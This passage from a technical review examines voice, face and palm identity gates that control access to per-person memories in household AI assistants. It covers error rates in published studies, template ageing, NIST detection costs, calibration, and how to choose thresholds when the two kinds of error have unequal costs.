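In the sweep, Zhang and colleagues varied only the threshold for changing a template. They kept the threshold for opening a memory at 0.489 and acknowledge that they didn't test other values. They set it at the equal error rate (EER) point for a bank of synthetic voices, without weighing the harm of a disclosure against that of a refusal.

The choice of test recordings made this threshold look good. Zhang and colleagues generated 120 candidate voices and kept 50 that the recogniser scored as sufficiently different from one another, which removed the pairs most likely to cause false matches. A real household can include such a pair, such as a mother and daughter who sound alike. They also regenerated a clip, up to four times, if its similarity to the speaker's reference voice was 0.489 or lower, which removed many of the recordings most likely to cause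 false non-matches. They acknowledge that using the same recogniser to screen the speech and run the gate can affect how hard the clean condition is.

Every question in the test came from one of the two people in the conversation, so the test included no strangers. All of its wrong authorizations gave one member access to another member's memory, and it does not measure how often a visitor would be wrongly authorized.

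### Four voices and misfiled facts

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues gave each conversation a parallel version in which two other voices used the same names but stated conflicting facts. They alternated sessions from the two versions, so the software had to distinguish four people. Out of 1,371 questions, the fixed policy now opened the wrong memory 18 times, the update policy 32 times and the all-samples policy 33 times. Gated updating again made no such errors and had the most correct answers, at 73.60%.

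Even with gated updating, one person's facts can end up in another person's profile. In the shifted two-person test, gated updating linked nearly 60 turns to the wrong profile. In the four-person test, it chose the wrong profile or created an unnecessary one for 3.75% of turns, or about 440 of 11,764. The scoring treats a profile as belonging to whoever spoke the turn that created it, even if the software later adds other people's facts, so a question can count as correctly authorized and still return something that another person said.

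Short turns had more errors. In the shifted condition, gated updating handled 99.1% of turns of at least two seconds correctly, but only 77.4% of those between one and two seconds. A request like "Read my messages" falls in or near the shorter group. Zhang and colleagues didn't control for other differences between short and long turns, and they didn't break down the private questions by length, so the effect of turn length on the gate itself is unknown.

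### Real voices after a year

LoCoMo-ID uses synthetic voices, which don't change with age or colds. To study how real voices change, Zhang and colleagues used SMIIP-TV, which contains recordings of 373 Mandarin speakers over 90 days. It also has recordings of 118 of those speakers from about a year later.

They used each person's earliest recording as the template. They set the threshold at 0.4751 so that about 2% of impostors in the first three days exceeded it, and left it unchanged after that. The table also includes ReDimNet2-B6, a newer and stronger recogniser with its own threshold, set the same way.

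| Time since enrolment | ECAPA-TDNN: rightful speaker rejected | ECAPA-TDNN: EER | ReDimNet2-B6: rightful speaker rejected | ReDimNet2-B6: EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 days | 29.8% | 9.7% | 5.19% | 3.34% |
| 60–100 days | 40.7% | 11.2% | 8.78% | 4.82% |
| 365–450 days | 55.6% | 14.0% | 12.96% | 6.35% |

After a year, the older recogniser rejected the rightful speaker more than half the time. The share of impostors it accepted fell from 2.0% to 1.4%, so in this test an old template caused lockouts but did not increase disclosures. When a system like EvoSpeakerMem rejects a voice in conversation, however, it creates a new profile, so these rejections split one user across several profiles. The stronger recogniser rejected the rightful speaker far less often, but its rejection rate also more than doubled.

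Template ageing has causes other than the body getting older. When Zhang and colleagues compared only people in a normal state, in a bedroom or dormitory with normal noise, the rejection rate on the first day was 16.4%, compared with 29.8% without these restrictions. It still rose to 29.7% after 60 to 100 days. Other differences between recordings may remain, and the group recorded after a year is smaller, so the researchers don't claim to have isolated the effect of time.

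Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *VoxAging*, found slower deterioration over longer periods. They collected weekly online videos of 293 people, spanning up to 17 years. The equal error rate (EER) of the voice recogniser ECAPA-TDNN rose from 4.07% to 5.36% over ten years for English speakers, and from 11.15% to 14.75% over four years for Mandarin speakers. The EER of the face recogniser ArcFace rose from 0.31% to 1.52% over ten years for the English speakers. These error rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers used the same kinds of face and voice recognisers to discard clips that didn't seem to match the person.

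The starting error rates in VoxAging matter at least as much as the increases. Before any time had passed, ECAPA-TDNN's EER on VoxAging's English speakers was already nearly five times its EER on VoxCeleb. A good VoxCeleb figure, such as EgoMem's, is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on other recordings.

EvoSpeakerMem's threshold of 0.489 gave equal error rates on synthetic voices, but the two rates would be far apart on the real voices in SMIIP-TV. There, a slightly lower threshold of 0.4751 already rejected 29.8% of rightful speakers on the first day and accepted 2% of impostors.

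A false match rate (FMR) of 2% gives a stranger about a 4% chance of matching someone in a two-person home. Fragmentation increases that chance because each surplus profile adds a template. In the shifted condition, gated updating left about 7.5 profiles per household, which would raise the chance to 14% if the comparisons were independent. The actual chance would be lower because templates of the same person resemble each other.

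Zhang and colleagues also arranged the SMIIP-TV recordings into streams with two to four speakers and tested several template policies under changes such as a different room, a tired or hoarse voice, or a year's absence. With only the first embedding as the template, 66% of links went to the right person. The share fell to 47% when the software averaged every linked turn into the template, and to 53% when it kept all samples. All three shares were above 97% on the synthetic two-person conversations.

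Keeping all samples made more wrong links but raised a combined measure that penalises both splitting and merging from 46.8% to 65.3%, so a developer who relied on that measure alone would again prefer this policy. There were more wrong links than a false match rate of 2% would suggest, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The test didn't include gated updating, which had no wrong authorizations on synthetic voices.

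Zhang and colleagues describe their gate as a simulated access protocol with no formal guarantee of privacy or authentication. They advise against using it for "security-critical authentication" and recommend that deployed systems let people inspect, correct and delete what is stored about them. The results on real voices support this advice.

### Rejoining split profiles

*Beyond Dyadic Memory* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VoxPolyMem, a system designed to repair fragmentation after it occurs. Like EvoSpeakerMem, it uses ECAPA-TDNN with one threshold for linking a turn to a speaker and a stricter one for updating the template. Its thresholds are 0.35 and 0.40, well below EvoSpeakerMem's 0.489 and 0.58.

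After each session, VoxPolyMem compares all the recordings in different profiles and merges profiles that appear to belong to the same person. A profile can merge only into one at least three times its size, and two profiles with several recordings each must be each other's best match. Waiting until the end of a session gives the software more evidence than a single turn does, but a mistaken merge would combine two people's entire histories.

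| Method | Synthetic speech | IEMOCAP (acted dialogues) | AMI (meetings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 90.3% | 57.4% | 70.3% |
| With gated updating | 97.5% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| With merging as well | 97.7% | 95.0% | 87.9% |

The figures are the shares of turns that the software attributed to the right speaker. Merging raised accuracy a great deal on the acted dialogues but hardly at all on the meetings, where the software still attributed about one turn in eight to the wrong speaker. The researchers also made the task easier by supplying the start and end of each utterance and leaving out overlapping speech in the meetings.

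Jia and colleagues calculated these shares after matching the software's anonymous labels to the real speakers in the way that gave the best total. This is a reasonable way to evaluate speaker tracking, but an assistant has to select whose memory to open before the best pairing can be calculated. Zhang and colleagues' method, which ties a profile permanently to its first speaker, is closer to what a user would experience. Jia and colleagues warn against basing high-stakes identity decisions on their results.

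### Filtering memories by face or palm

*Personalizing LLM Agent Memory Using Biometrics* (Qian, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes Bio-Memory, a system that attaches a face or palmprint embedding to every stored note. Bio-Memory first compares the person asking with the embedding on each note and discards the notes that don't match. It then searches the remaining notes for those relevant to the question. If it searched first, other people's notes could take up places in the results. If no note matches the person, the language model receives no personal memory.

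To test this, Qian and colleagues put the ten LoCoMo conversations into one shared memory and assigned each conversation a person from a public collection of faces or palmprints. They then asked the same questions as the owner, using another image of the person assigned to the conversation, and as a non-owner, using an image of one of the other users. To save cost, they used a 10% sample of the questions.

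Each answer's F1 score measures how many words it shares with the reference answer. Across seven face collections, average F1 was between 28.6% and 31.4% for owners and between 3.6% and 5.2% for non-owners. The gap between the two groups ranged from 23.6 to 27.3 percentage points for faces and from 20.1 to 25.8 points for palmprints.

These gaps show that the filter has a large effect, but Qian and colleagues don't report false matches and false rejections separately, and we can't work out from the published averages how often the filter let non-owners through. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, owners scored 30.4% and non-owners 4.6%. The filter would have failed for about 15% of non-owners' queries if they scored nothing when it blocked them and as much as an owner when it failed. But it may never have failed, because non-owners could have earned their whole score from guesses that happened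 to share words with the right answer.

Asking more questions wouldn't settle this, because ten users form only 45 pairs. Without a run in which the filter is off, the owner's score also can't show how many answers owners lost because the system failed to recognise them.

Qian and colleagues set the threshold where the distributions of owner and non-owner similarity scores cross. At that point, making the threshold slightly stricter raises the false non-match rate (FNMR) by as much as it lowers the FMR. This threshold minimises the average harm from errors if both kinds are equally harmful and half of all attempts come from impostors.

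Neither condition is likely to hold in a home. Most requests come from the rightful user, which favors a looser threshold, but a disclosure usually does more harm than a refusal, which favors a stricter one. There's no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. In its speaker evaluations, NIST sets explicit values for both the share of genuine speakers and the relative weight of the two errors.

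The researchers also set a separate threshold for each collection, using comparisons from that collection. This tests the idea under favourable conditions, but a developer can't know in advance which collection the faces in a particular home will resemble.

### Leaving recognition to the language model

Some language models accept audio directly, so a developer might ask the model who is speaking instead of adding a separate recogniser. *MSU-Bench* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models on recordings of telephone calls, meetings, podcasts and films. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 69% on finding a particular speaker and 75% on verifying one. The best open model on verification, MiMoAudio, scored 48%.

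Zhang and colleagues gave an audio model access to an ECAPA-TDNN tool with a persistent list of speakers, which raised its scores to 96.6% for finding a speaker and 79.4% for verification. Their tool received the start and end times of each stretch of speech, which makes the task easier. Verification is the task closest to an identity gate, and its gain was small. It was about four percentage points, which would be about six questions at MSU-Bench's average of about 144 per task. The main arguments for a dedicated recogniser are the result for finding a speaker and the similarity score, which gives developers a threshold to adjust.

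Sun and colleagues also found that weaker models often erred by choosing "unknown", whereas stronger models' mistakes shifted towards attributing information to the wrong speaker. In an assistant, the first kind of mistake would be a refusal and the second could be a disclosure, so a more accurate model's mistakes aren't necessarily safer.

Having no identity gate is also risky. In *AFA*, Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026) gave a language model one shared record of two people's histories and alternated questions from each person. When a rock fan asked about clothes, the model gave advice about pastel hair colours, which came from the other person's conversation about dyeing hair for Easter. Only 35.7% of answers were closer to the right person's profile than to the other's, compared with 61.3% when the model had separate profiles.

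That comparison assumed that the system always recognised the speaker. Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested recognition separately and report 100% accuracy, but on 50 clips of five synthetic voices. Even if the clips were independent, this result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. All five voices were enrolled, so the test did not measure how the system responds to strangers. They leave the effect of recognition errors on the assistant to future work.

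*ICM-Bench* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognition error by M3-Agent, an assistant that watches videos and links faces and voices to numbered characters. In one clip, two people at a desk discuss a software fault. M3-Agent assigned all three stretches of speech to the same character, and its stored memory describes that character as working next to and talking to itself. It also names the character Sarah, which one speaker had called the other. Anything the assistant later stored about either person could end up under that name.

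Overall answer scores may not reveal such errors. When Ren and colleagues switched off M3-Agent's face processing, its accuracy on a general video-memory test rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, or 16 more correct answers out of 575. On their own test, whose questions are about particular people over a year of video, the same change lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 41.0%.

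## Choosing a threshold when errors have unequal costs: the NIST speaker evaluations

In its speaker recognition evaluations, NIST states as numbers how much worse one kind of error is than the other and how often the wrong person will try to get in. Many developers choose a threshold without stating either. The evaluations began in 1996 with ten systems and 4,000 trials. *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024) reports that recent rounds typically involve hundreds of systems and millions of trials. The latest round was in 2024, and researchers were still analyzing its data at the Odyssey 2026 workshop, in a session called *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis*.

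### The detection cost function

In each voice trial, a system receives one or three recordings of a target person and must decide whether that person speaks in a test recording. The NIST (2024) evaluation plan specifies 5 to 60 seconds of test speech from telephone calls or videos, in Tunisian Arabic, French or English. Other tracks use faces, or faces and voices together. No trial compares a man with a woman, so the test leaves out the impostors who are easiest to reject.

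NIST calls a false non-match a "miss" and a false match a "false alarm". Its detection cost function is the average cost of errors per trial:

cost = C_FNM × p × FNMR + C_FM × (1 − p) × FMR

Here C_FNM is the cost of a false non-match, C_FM is the cost of a false match, and p is the prior probability, before the software hears the voice, that the speaker is the claimed person. The value of p is an assumption about how people will use the system. It needn't match the share of genuine trials in the test, because NIST measures the two error rates separately.

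The 2024 plan sets both costs at 1 and uses two values of p, 0.01 and 0.005. With p = 0.01, 99 of every 100 voices belong to somebody else, as might happen when an investigator searches many recordings for one person. Rejecting everybody would then cost only 0.01 per trial, so a raw cost of 0.008 looks tiny but is barely an improvement. NIST therefore divides the cost by that of the better of two trivial systems, one that always accepts and one that always rejects. With these values, the result simplifies to

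normalised cost = FNMR + β × FMR, where β = C_FM(1 − p) / (C_FNM p)

and β is 99 or 199. The official score is the average over both values and over subsets of the trials, such as men and women. A normalised cost above 1 means that the owner would do better to throw the system away and always make the same decision, as Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out.

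Ahmed and Imtiaz's figures for the voice recogniser ECAPA-TDNN show how much the threshold matters. At a threshold that gives an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 5.1%, the normalised costs are 0.15 for β = 99 and 0.25 for β = 199. At the equal error rate (EER) of 0.9%, they rise to 0.90 and 1.80. The recogniser is very useful at the first threshold, but at the second it is worse than rejecting everybody when β = 199.

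Costs and priors affect the normalised cost only through β, so different combinations of them can lead to the same score. If 90% of requests to an assistant come from the claimed person and a false match is assigned a cost 891 times that of a false refusal, β is 99. NIST's figures are therefore relevant to a gate that protects payments, even though NIST had a different situation in mind, but they are less informative about a gate for playlists.

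### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the software has heard the voice and calculated a probability q that the speaker is the claimed person. This is the posterior probability. If the software accepts, it makes an error with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is C_FM(1 − q). If it refuses, the expected cost is C_FNM q. Accepting is cheaper when

C_FM(1 − q) < C_FNM q, or q / (1 − q) > C_FM / C_FNM

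The left side of the second inequality is the odds that the speaker is the claimed person. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the odds before hearing the voice, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the voice evidence is if the speaker is the claimed person than if the speaker is someone else. Substituting this and moving the prior odds to the right gives the rule:

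accept if LR > C_FM(1 − p) / (C_FNM p)

*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) derives the same threshold, which NIST calls β. Systems submitted to NIST report the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so NIST applies thresholds of log 99 and log 199, or about 4.6 and 5.3.

Under this rule, the supplier of the recogniser provides the likelihood ratio, and the developer of the assistant provides the prior and the error costs. The developer can therefore change the threshold for each request without retraining the recogniser.

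### One voice and three requests

This table is for an assistant where p = 0.9 and the cost of wrongly refusing a request is 1. The costs of a false match are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Request | Cost of a false match | Accept if LR exceeds | Accept if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | 1 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Read messages | 50 | 5.6 | 0.980 |
| Make a payment | 1,000 | 111 | 0.999 |

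If somebody's voice gives a likelihood ratio of 20, the assistant should play music and read messages but refuse the payment. It should play music even when the evidence favours a different speaker by up to nine to one, because nine out of ten requests come from the right person and a mistake does little harm.

The thresholds depend heavily on the prior, p. At a party, p might fall to 0.5, and the three likelihood ratio thresholds would rise to 1, 50 and 1,000. A ratio of 20 would then be enough only for music. Brümmer and colleagues note that software can't work out p from the recording or learn it from an ordinary training collection, since p depends entirely on the application. A developer could estimate it in a pilot by asking households to confirm who made each request, but would need a separate estimate for each kind of request, because guests may ask for songs much more often than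 they try to send money.

In a shared home, "someone else" includes people whose voices the assistant knows. Suppose Anna makes 60% of requests, her sister Beth 30% and guests 10%. A recording is 200 times more probable if it comes from Anna than from a random guest, and 40 times more probable if it comes from Beth. Multiplying each speaker's ratio by their prior gives 120 for Anna, 12 for Beth and 0.1 for guests, so the probability that Anna is speaking is 91%. The assistant should not read Anna's messages aloud, because that requires 98% and there is a 9% chance that it is talking to Beth. If the software compared Anna only with a random stranger, it would read them, because her prior of 0.6 would give a threshold of 33 and her ratio of 200 is above it.

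### A third choice

A gate can open the inbox, refuse, or require a step-up check, such as a PIN. Ferrer makes the same point with a medical example, in which a patient either has a tumour or doesn't, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests.

Let the check cost 0.2, a fifth as much as a wrongful refusal, and assume for now that the rightful user always passes it and an impostor always fails. For reading messages, the three expected costs are:

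- Accept: 50 × (1 − q)
- Refuse: q
- Ask: 0.2

Accepting has a lower expected cost than asking only if 1 − q is below 0.2/50, that is, if q is above 0.996. Refusing has a lower expected cost than asking only if q is below 0.2. The assistant should ask for the PIN for any q in between. With p = 0.9, it should accept at a likelihood ratio above about 28 and refuse below about 0.03. When the gate could only accept or refuse, it accepted anything above 5.6. For the voice with a ratio of 20, the assistant previously opened the messages, but now it asks for the PIN.

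With a PIN check available, the gate therefore no longer opens the inbox on fairly good evidence or turns away someone whose voice is hoarse. Approving a payment on voice alone would require q above 0.9998, or a likelihood ratio of about 555, so nearly everyone would have to use the PIN.

Checks can also be too burdensome or too weak. For music, asking is never the best choice if its cost exceeds 0.5, and many people would find typing a PIN as annoying as not getting their song. For messages, the main danger is that the wrong person passes the check. If a fifth of the people who might be mistaken for the owner know the household PIN, the cost of asking is 0.2 + 10 × (1 − q), and asking is the best choice only when q is between about 0.927 and 0.995. Below that range, the assistant should refuse.

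### Microsoft's thresholds for different uses

Suppliers have given similar advice without a formula. Microsoft recommended a stricter threshold for banking than for personalised content. It also suggested second checks, such as an access code sent to the customer's phone or a human agent who could ask security questions if the customer had a sore throat. It told businesses using the system to adjust the threshold until the balance of errors met their objectives, but gave no method for stating those objectives as costs. The scores measured similarity, not probability, so a score at the default threshold of 0.5 didn't mean a 50% chance that the speaker was the right person.

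Microsoft suggested starting with 50 speakers and 20 trials each. This is sensible for catching gross errors, but 50 speakers form only 1,225 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a test with no false matches would show only that the FMR is below about 0.24%. Microsoft also stated in the guidance that it had not tested the service on people with speech disorders or on minors, and a family assistant would have to expect at least minors among its users.

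The service no longer exists. Microsoft announced that it would retire speaker recognition on 30 September 2025, according to Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on the company's question-and-answer site. Microsoft's real-time transcription still separates speakers but gives them generic labels such as "Guest-1". Microsoft hasn't replaced the service, according to *State of Speaker Recognition*, a page from Picovoice, a competing supplier.

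### Minimum and actual cost

The rule for the threshold works only if the likelihood ratios are right. Most recognisers produce a similarity score, and a calibration step turns it into a log-likelihood ratio, commonly by multiplying the score by one number and adding another. Developers fit the two numbers to pairs of recordings for which they know whether the speaker is the same.

Suppose the fitted formula is 20 × similarity − 9. A similarity of 0.62 gives a log-likelihood ratio of 3.4 and a likelihood ratio of 30, enough to open messages when p = 0.9. If the assistant is then moved to a room with an echo that lowers everyone's similarity by 0.1, the same speaker scores 0.52, the likelihood ratio falls to about 4, and the assistant does not open them. The recogniser still separates people as well as before, and adding 2 to the formula would correct the error completely, but the developer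 would have to know that the scores had shifted.

NIST separates these two kinds of failure by calculating the cost twice. The actual cost uses the thresholds log 99 and log 199, which the system's developers know in advance. The minimum cost uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost once NIST knows who was speaking. The minimum cost therefore measures how well the scores separate people, and the difference between the actual and minimum costs measures how much the system loses through poor calibration. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2025) recommends a general version of this difference, the calibration loss, for evaluating any kind of classifier.

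Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, in *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, analysed their 2024 entry after NIST released the results. They had recordings of only 20 people that matched the evaluation conditions, and they needed these recordings both to adapt and to calibrate their recognisers. They compared several ways of doing this for one recogniser.

| Recordings used for calibration | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
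|---|---|---|
| None | 0.635 | 0.930 |
| People the recogniser had not adapted to | 0.635 | 0.637 |
| The same people it had adapted to | 0.635 | 1.030 |
| A mixture of these calibrations | 0.635 | 0.745 |

The minimum cost is identical in every row because the recogniser is the same. Calibrating on familiar people gave worse results than not calibrating, and slightly worse results than rejecting everybody. The recogniser had learned to separate those 20 people unusually well, so the calibration step treated moderate scores as much stronger evidence than they were for strangers. For the second row, the team split the 20 people into two groups, adapted the recogniser to one and calibrated it on the other. They found out that this was best only after the evaluation. They had been uncertain when they submitted their systems, which used the mixture.

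A developer of a household assistant is in the same position if they tune the recogniser and choose its threshold with the same volunteers. The error rates will look good, and the developer won't be able to detect the problem from the data until new people use the product.

A developer can check whether an assistant's likelihood ratios are calibrated by counting the impostors who get high ones. By definition, calibrated values around 100 are 100 times as common among genuine speakers as among impostors, and for higher values the difference is even larger. Fewer than 1 in 100 impostors can therefore get a calibrated ratio above 100. If more do in a test, the assistant's ratios overstate the evidence.

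### Results from the 2024 evaluation

Eleven teams from 26 sites took part. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results without ranking the entrants by name. Villalba and colleagues published their own figures, as did Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025) in *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*. The table gives the scores of their main voice entries. "Restricted" means the team trained only on recordings NIST had specified.

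| Team | Training data | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalba and colleagues | Restricted | 0.547 | 0.574 |
| Cumani and colleagues | Restricted | 0.514 | 0.530 |
| Villalba and colleagues | Unrestricted | 0.318 | 0.366 |
| Cumani and colleagues | Unrestricted | 0.380 | 0.387 |

Both teams kept the gap fairly small, so most of the remaining cost comes from voices that the systems couldn't separate. For example, a system that rejected 22% of genuine speakers and accepted 0.1% of impostors at both thresholds would score about 0.37. Experts combining several recognisers are still far from building a gate that accepts very few strangers and rarely rejects the owner, at least on telephone calls and videos.

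Face recognition did much better. The face system of Villalba and colleagues had an actual cost of 0.169, and combining face and voice lowered this to 0.087 with unrestricted training data. Greenberg and colleagues report large gains from combining the two across the evaluation. They also found that some systems did better when enrolling a person from three 10-second recordings than from three 60-second ones, and that the overall difference between the two lengths was smaller than they expected. This is encouraging for household products, because users won't record three minutes of speech to enroll.

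### Calibration under changed conditions

A system's decisions can be worse on easier recordings. One of the voice systems of Villalba and colleagues had a minimum cost of 0.671 and an actual cost of 0.686 on the 2024 evaluation. On development recordings from the 2021 evaluation, whose speakers used English, Mandarin and Cantonese, its minimum cost was only 0.453, which means it separated these speakers better. But its actual cost was 1.715, so anyone who relied on its likelihood ratios would have done far better by rejecting everybody.

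The cost also rises when the enrolment and test recordings differ. The team's improved entry with restricted training data had an actual cost of 0.439 when both recordings came from the same kind of source and 0.644 when one was a telephone call and the other a video. A change of language had less effect, raising the cost from 0.527 to 0.556. Someone who enrols by speaking into a phone and then talks to a device across the kitchen may create a mismatch of source, the more harmful of the two.

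One remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition. Cumani and colleagues fitted a different formula for each combination of sources, which reduced the minimum cost of one of their classifiers from 0.606 to 0.572. Using several formulas can change the minimum cost, unlike using one, because it shifts the scores of some trials relative to others. The researchers also tried adaptive s-norm, which EgoMem uses for the same purpose, but it raised the cost to 0.720. They suggest that they had too few matching recordings from different people to build a good cohort.

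*Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) likewise found that adaptive s-norm helped on one collection and hurt on another. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it raised the share of enrolled speakers that the system correctly detected from 81.6% to 82.8% on an in-house collection, but lowered it from 87.9% to 83.2% on a benchmark. A different calibration, using the templates of the other enrolled people, raised the share on both, to 85.3% and 91.1%. This method could suit households because a shared assistant already stores those templates, though a family of three would provide few of them.

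Conditions can also vary from one request to the next. *AMECxSV* (2026), which concerns speakers who switch languages, notes that a single calibration can't adjust to the language or length of each recording. *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition* describes a system that selects calibration recordings to match each trial and declines to answer if it can't find enough of them. In an assistant, a shortage of matching recordings would be another reason to ask for a PIN. Even a posterior of 0.997 should not open an inbox if the software has never been calibrated on similar recordings.

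An assistant could try to recalibrate itself on unlabelled speech from its new home. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested several ways of recalibrating a detector of synthetic speech on unlabelled recordings. The task differs from speaker recognition, but the threshold problem is the same. On one collection of recordings, the best method reduced the share of genuine speech that the detector rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. On another, it made the detector accept every fake, because it assumed that genuine and fake recordings were about equally common when 96% of the collection was fake. An assistant would have a similar difficulty with household speech, because the share that came from visitors would be unknown.

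### What the EER tells a deployer

The detector that Zhou and Wang studied had an EER of 0.21% on the recordings used to set its threshold. On new recordings its EER was 11.2%, but the old threshold rejected 78.7% of genuine speech. The EER assumes the ideal threshold for the test at hand, which nobody knows when a product goes on sale. Zhou and Wang also prove that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the EER the same, so bad calibration doesn't affect it. The four calibrations in the table from Villalba and colleagues would therefore all have the same EER, although their actual costs ranged from 0.637 to 1.030.

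A lower EER doesn't guarantee a lower cost either. Two of the team's systems had EERs of 7.8% and 8.4%, but their actual costs were 0.681 and 0.628, so the one with the higher EER was the better choice at NIST's thresholds. Researchers still rank systems by EER. The *Evaluation Plan* for TidyVoice, a 2026 speaker verification challenge, uses the EER as its main measure and the minimum detection cost as its second, neither of which penalises poor calibration.

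Brümmer and colleagues give the best defence of the EER. The two error rates are equal at the EER threshold, so the overall error rate there equals the EER whatever the mix of genuine and impostor trials. The best threshold for a particular mix does at least as well. If p is the proportion of genuine trials, always accepting gives an error rate of 1 − p, and always rejecting gives p. The lowest achievable error rate is therefore at most the smallest of the EER, p and 1 − p. With the best threshold, a recogniser with an EER of 3.6%, like the main unrestricted entry of Villalba and colleagues, makes at most 3.6 errors per 100 trials, and at most one if 99 of the 100 come from the rightful user.

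The same reasoning gives an upper limit on cost. At the EER threshold, the expected cost per request is the EER multiplied by C_FNM p + C_FM(1 − p). In the messages example with p = 0.9, that is 3.6% of 5.9, or about 0.21. Refusing every request would cost 0.9, so the EER alone shows that this recogniser could be useful for messages. For payments, the limit is 3.6% of 100.9, or about 3.6, which is four times the cost of refusing every request. The recogniser may still be useful for payments at a stricter threshold, but a developer can't tell from the EER.

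All of this assumes good calibration. Brümmer and colleagues tested one system on three collections, including one of very clean speech where the EER was about 0.1%. Its calibration failed on the clean speech, and its actual error rate was far above both the EER and the rate it would have had by ignoring the voices. So a low EER is evidence that the recogniser could make a good gate under the test conditions. A deployer still needs the FMR and FNMR at the threshold the product will use, measured on recordings that were not used to choose it.

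### Can anyone price a disclosure?

The cost of 50 for reading someone's messages to the wrong person is hard to defend as a measurement, because the messages might be about groceries or a diagnosis. The harm also falls on someone other than the person who enjoys the convenience. If Anna hears Beth's messages, Beth is not compensated by the thousands of times the gate opened quickly for Anna, and she may not accept that any amount of convenience makes up for the harm.

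Brümmer and colleagues reply that refusing to state the costs doesn't remove them from the decision, because any threshold on a likelihood ratio implies a weighting of the two errors. If p = 0.9 and the gate opens at a ratio of 1, its developer is treating a false match as nine times as bad as a refusal, whether or not they have thought about it. Ferrer continues to defend explicit costs in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025), which argues that they are easier to interpret than the usual summary scores and easier to adapt to an application. The reply seems right that developers can't avoid a trade-off, but it doesn't show that they know what the weighting should be or that they are the right people to choose it.

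A household doesn't need to agree on exactly how much worse a false match is than a refusal. Suppose its members agree only that it is between 20 and 500 times as bad, and that a PIN check is 0.2 times as bad as a refusal. If the prior probability that the speaker is the genuine user is p = 0.9, the assistant should accept without a PIN at likelihood ratios above 11 using the lower figure, and above 278 using the higher one. Above 278, it can therefore accept under either figure. At a likelihood ratio of 50, accepting has an expected cost between 0.04 and 1.11, compared with 0.2 for asking for a PIN. Asking is at most 0.16 worse than the best choice, while accepting can be 0.91 worse. Having such an easy second check makes the exact figure much less important, because the disagreement then affects only how often people have to type a PIN.

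Researchers can also evaluate recognisers over a range of error costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends different measures depending on whether those costs are known. If they are uncertain, it favours measures such as log loss, which average performance over many thresholds. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) account for uncertain costs when training neural networks and report lower error costs than with the usual training objectives.

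### A ceiling on false matches

A developer can also set a threshold without deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other, by fixing the highest acceptable FMR and then making the FNMR as low as possible within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in the 1930s that no decision rule achieves a lower FNMR under such a limit than a threshold on the likelihood ratio, provided that the ratio is correct. In practice, a developer who wants an FMR of at most 0.1% can score 10,000 impostor comparisons, set the threshold so that no more than ten exceed it, and then measure how many genuine users it rejects. Standards for phone unlocking and sign-in also set ceilings on the FMR.

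For an assistant that searches several templates, the ceiling should apply to a stranger's chance of matching any of them. With six people enrolled, a ceiling of 0.1% requires an FMR of about 0.017% per comparison. Stricter ceilings can cause the system to miss more enrolled speakers. In the benchmark results of *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, the uncorrected system detected 92.2% of enrolled speakers with a ceiling of 5% on false alarms, but only 82.2% with a ceiling of 0.5%.

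Brümmer and colleagues sharply criticise this method. The ceiling is certain to hold only on the recordings that the developer used to set it, and the FMR may be higher on others. They also argue that a badly chosen ceiling is as harmful as badly chosen costs. A ceiling on the FMR does not limit refusals, so a gate that meets it can still reject most rightful users. In the year-long voice test by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the threshold kept the FMR at about 2% or less but came to reject more than half of rightful speakers.

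Ferrer adds that a fixed error rate implies different costs for each recogniser. If a supplier develops a much better one, the developer will lower the threshold until the FMR is back at the ceiling. The owner then gets fewer refusals but no additional privacy, although the better recogniser could have provided both. Ferrer proposes instead choosing the costs that would produce the desired error rate with a baseline system, and keeping those costs for later systems.

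These are good reasons to report more than a single point on the curve, but they don't address the concern about who bears the harm. The cost rule minimises the average cost, so it lowers the threshold when impostors are rare. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the likelihood ratio needed to hear messages falls from 5.6 to 0.5. This is efficient because there are fewer visitors to keep out, but a visitor who does try is more likely to get in. A ceiling on the false match rate stays the same when the owner uses the assistant more often. It is also easier to explain to Beth, who can be told that at most one stranger in a thousand will get access to her messages.

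To combine the two methods, a developer can calculate the threshold from the costs, then raise it wherever the FMR would exceed the ceiling. In the home where p is 0.99, the developer would use the ceiling to set the threshold for playing messages and the costs to set the threshold for asking for a PIN.

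## Published error limits for phone unlocking and sign-in

Phone makers and standards bodies set limits on false matches and publish many of those limits. An iPhone owner can look up the chance that a stranger's face will unlock the phone. Yao and colleagues do not report an equivalent figure for EgoMem at its deployed threshold.

### Face ID and its exceptions

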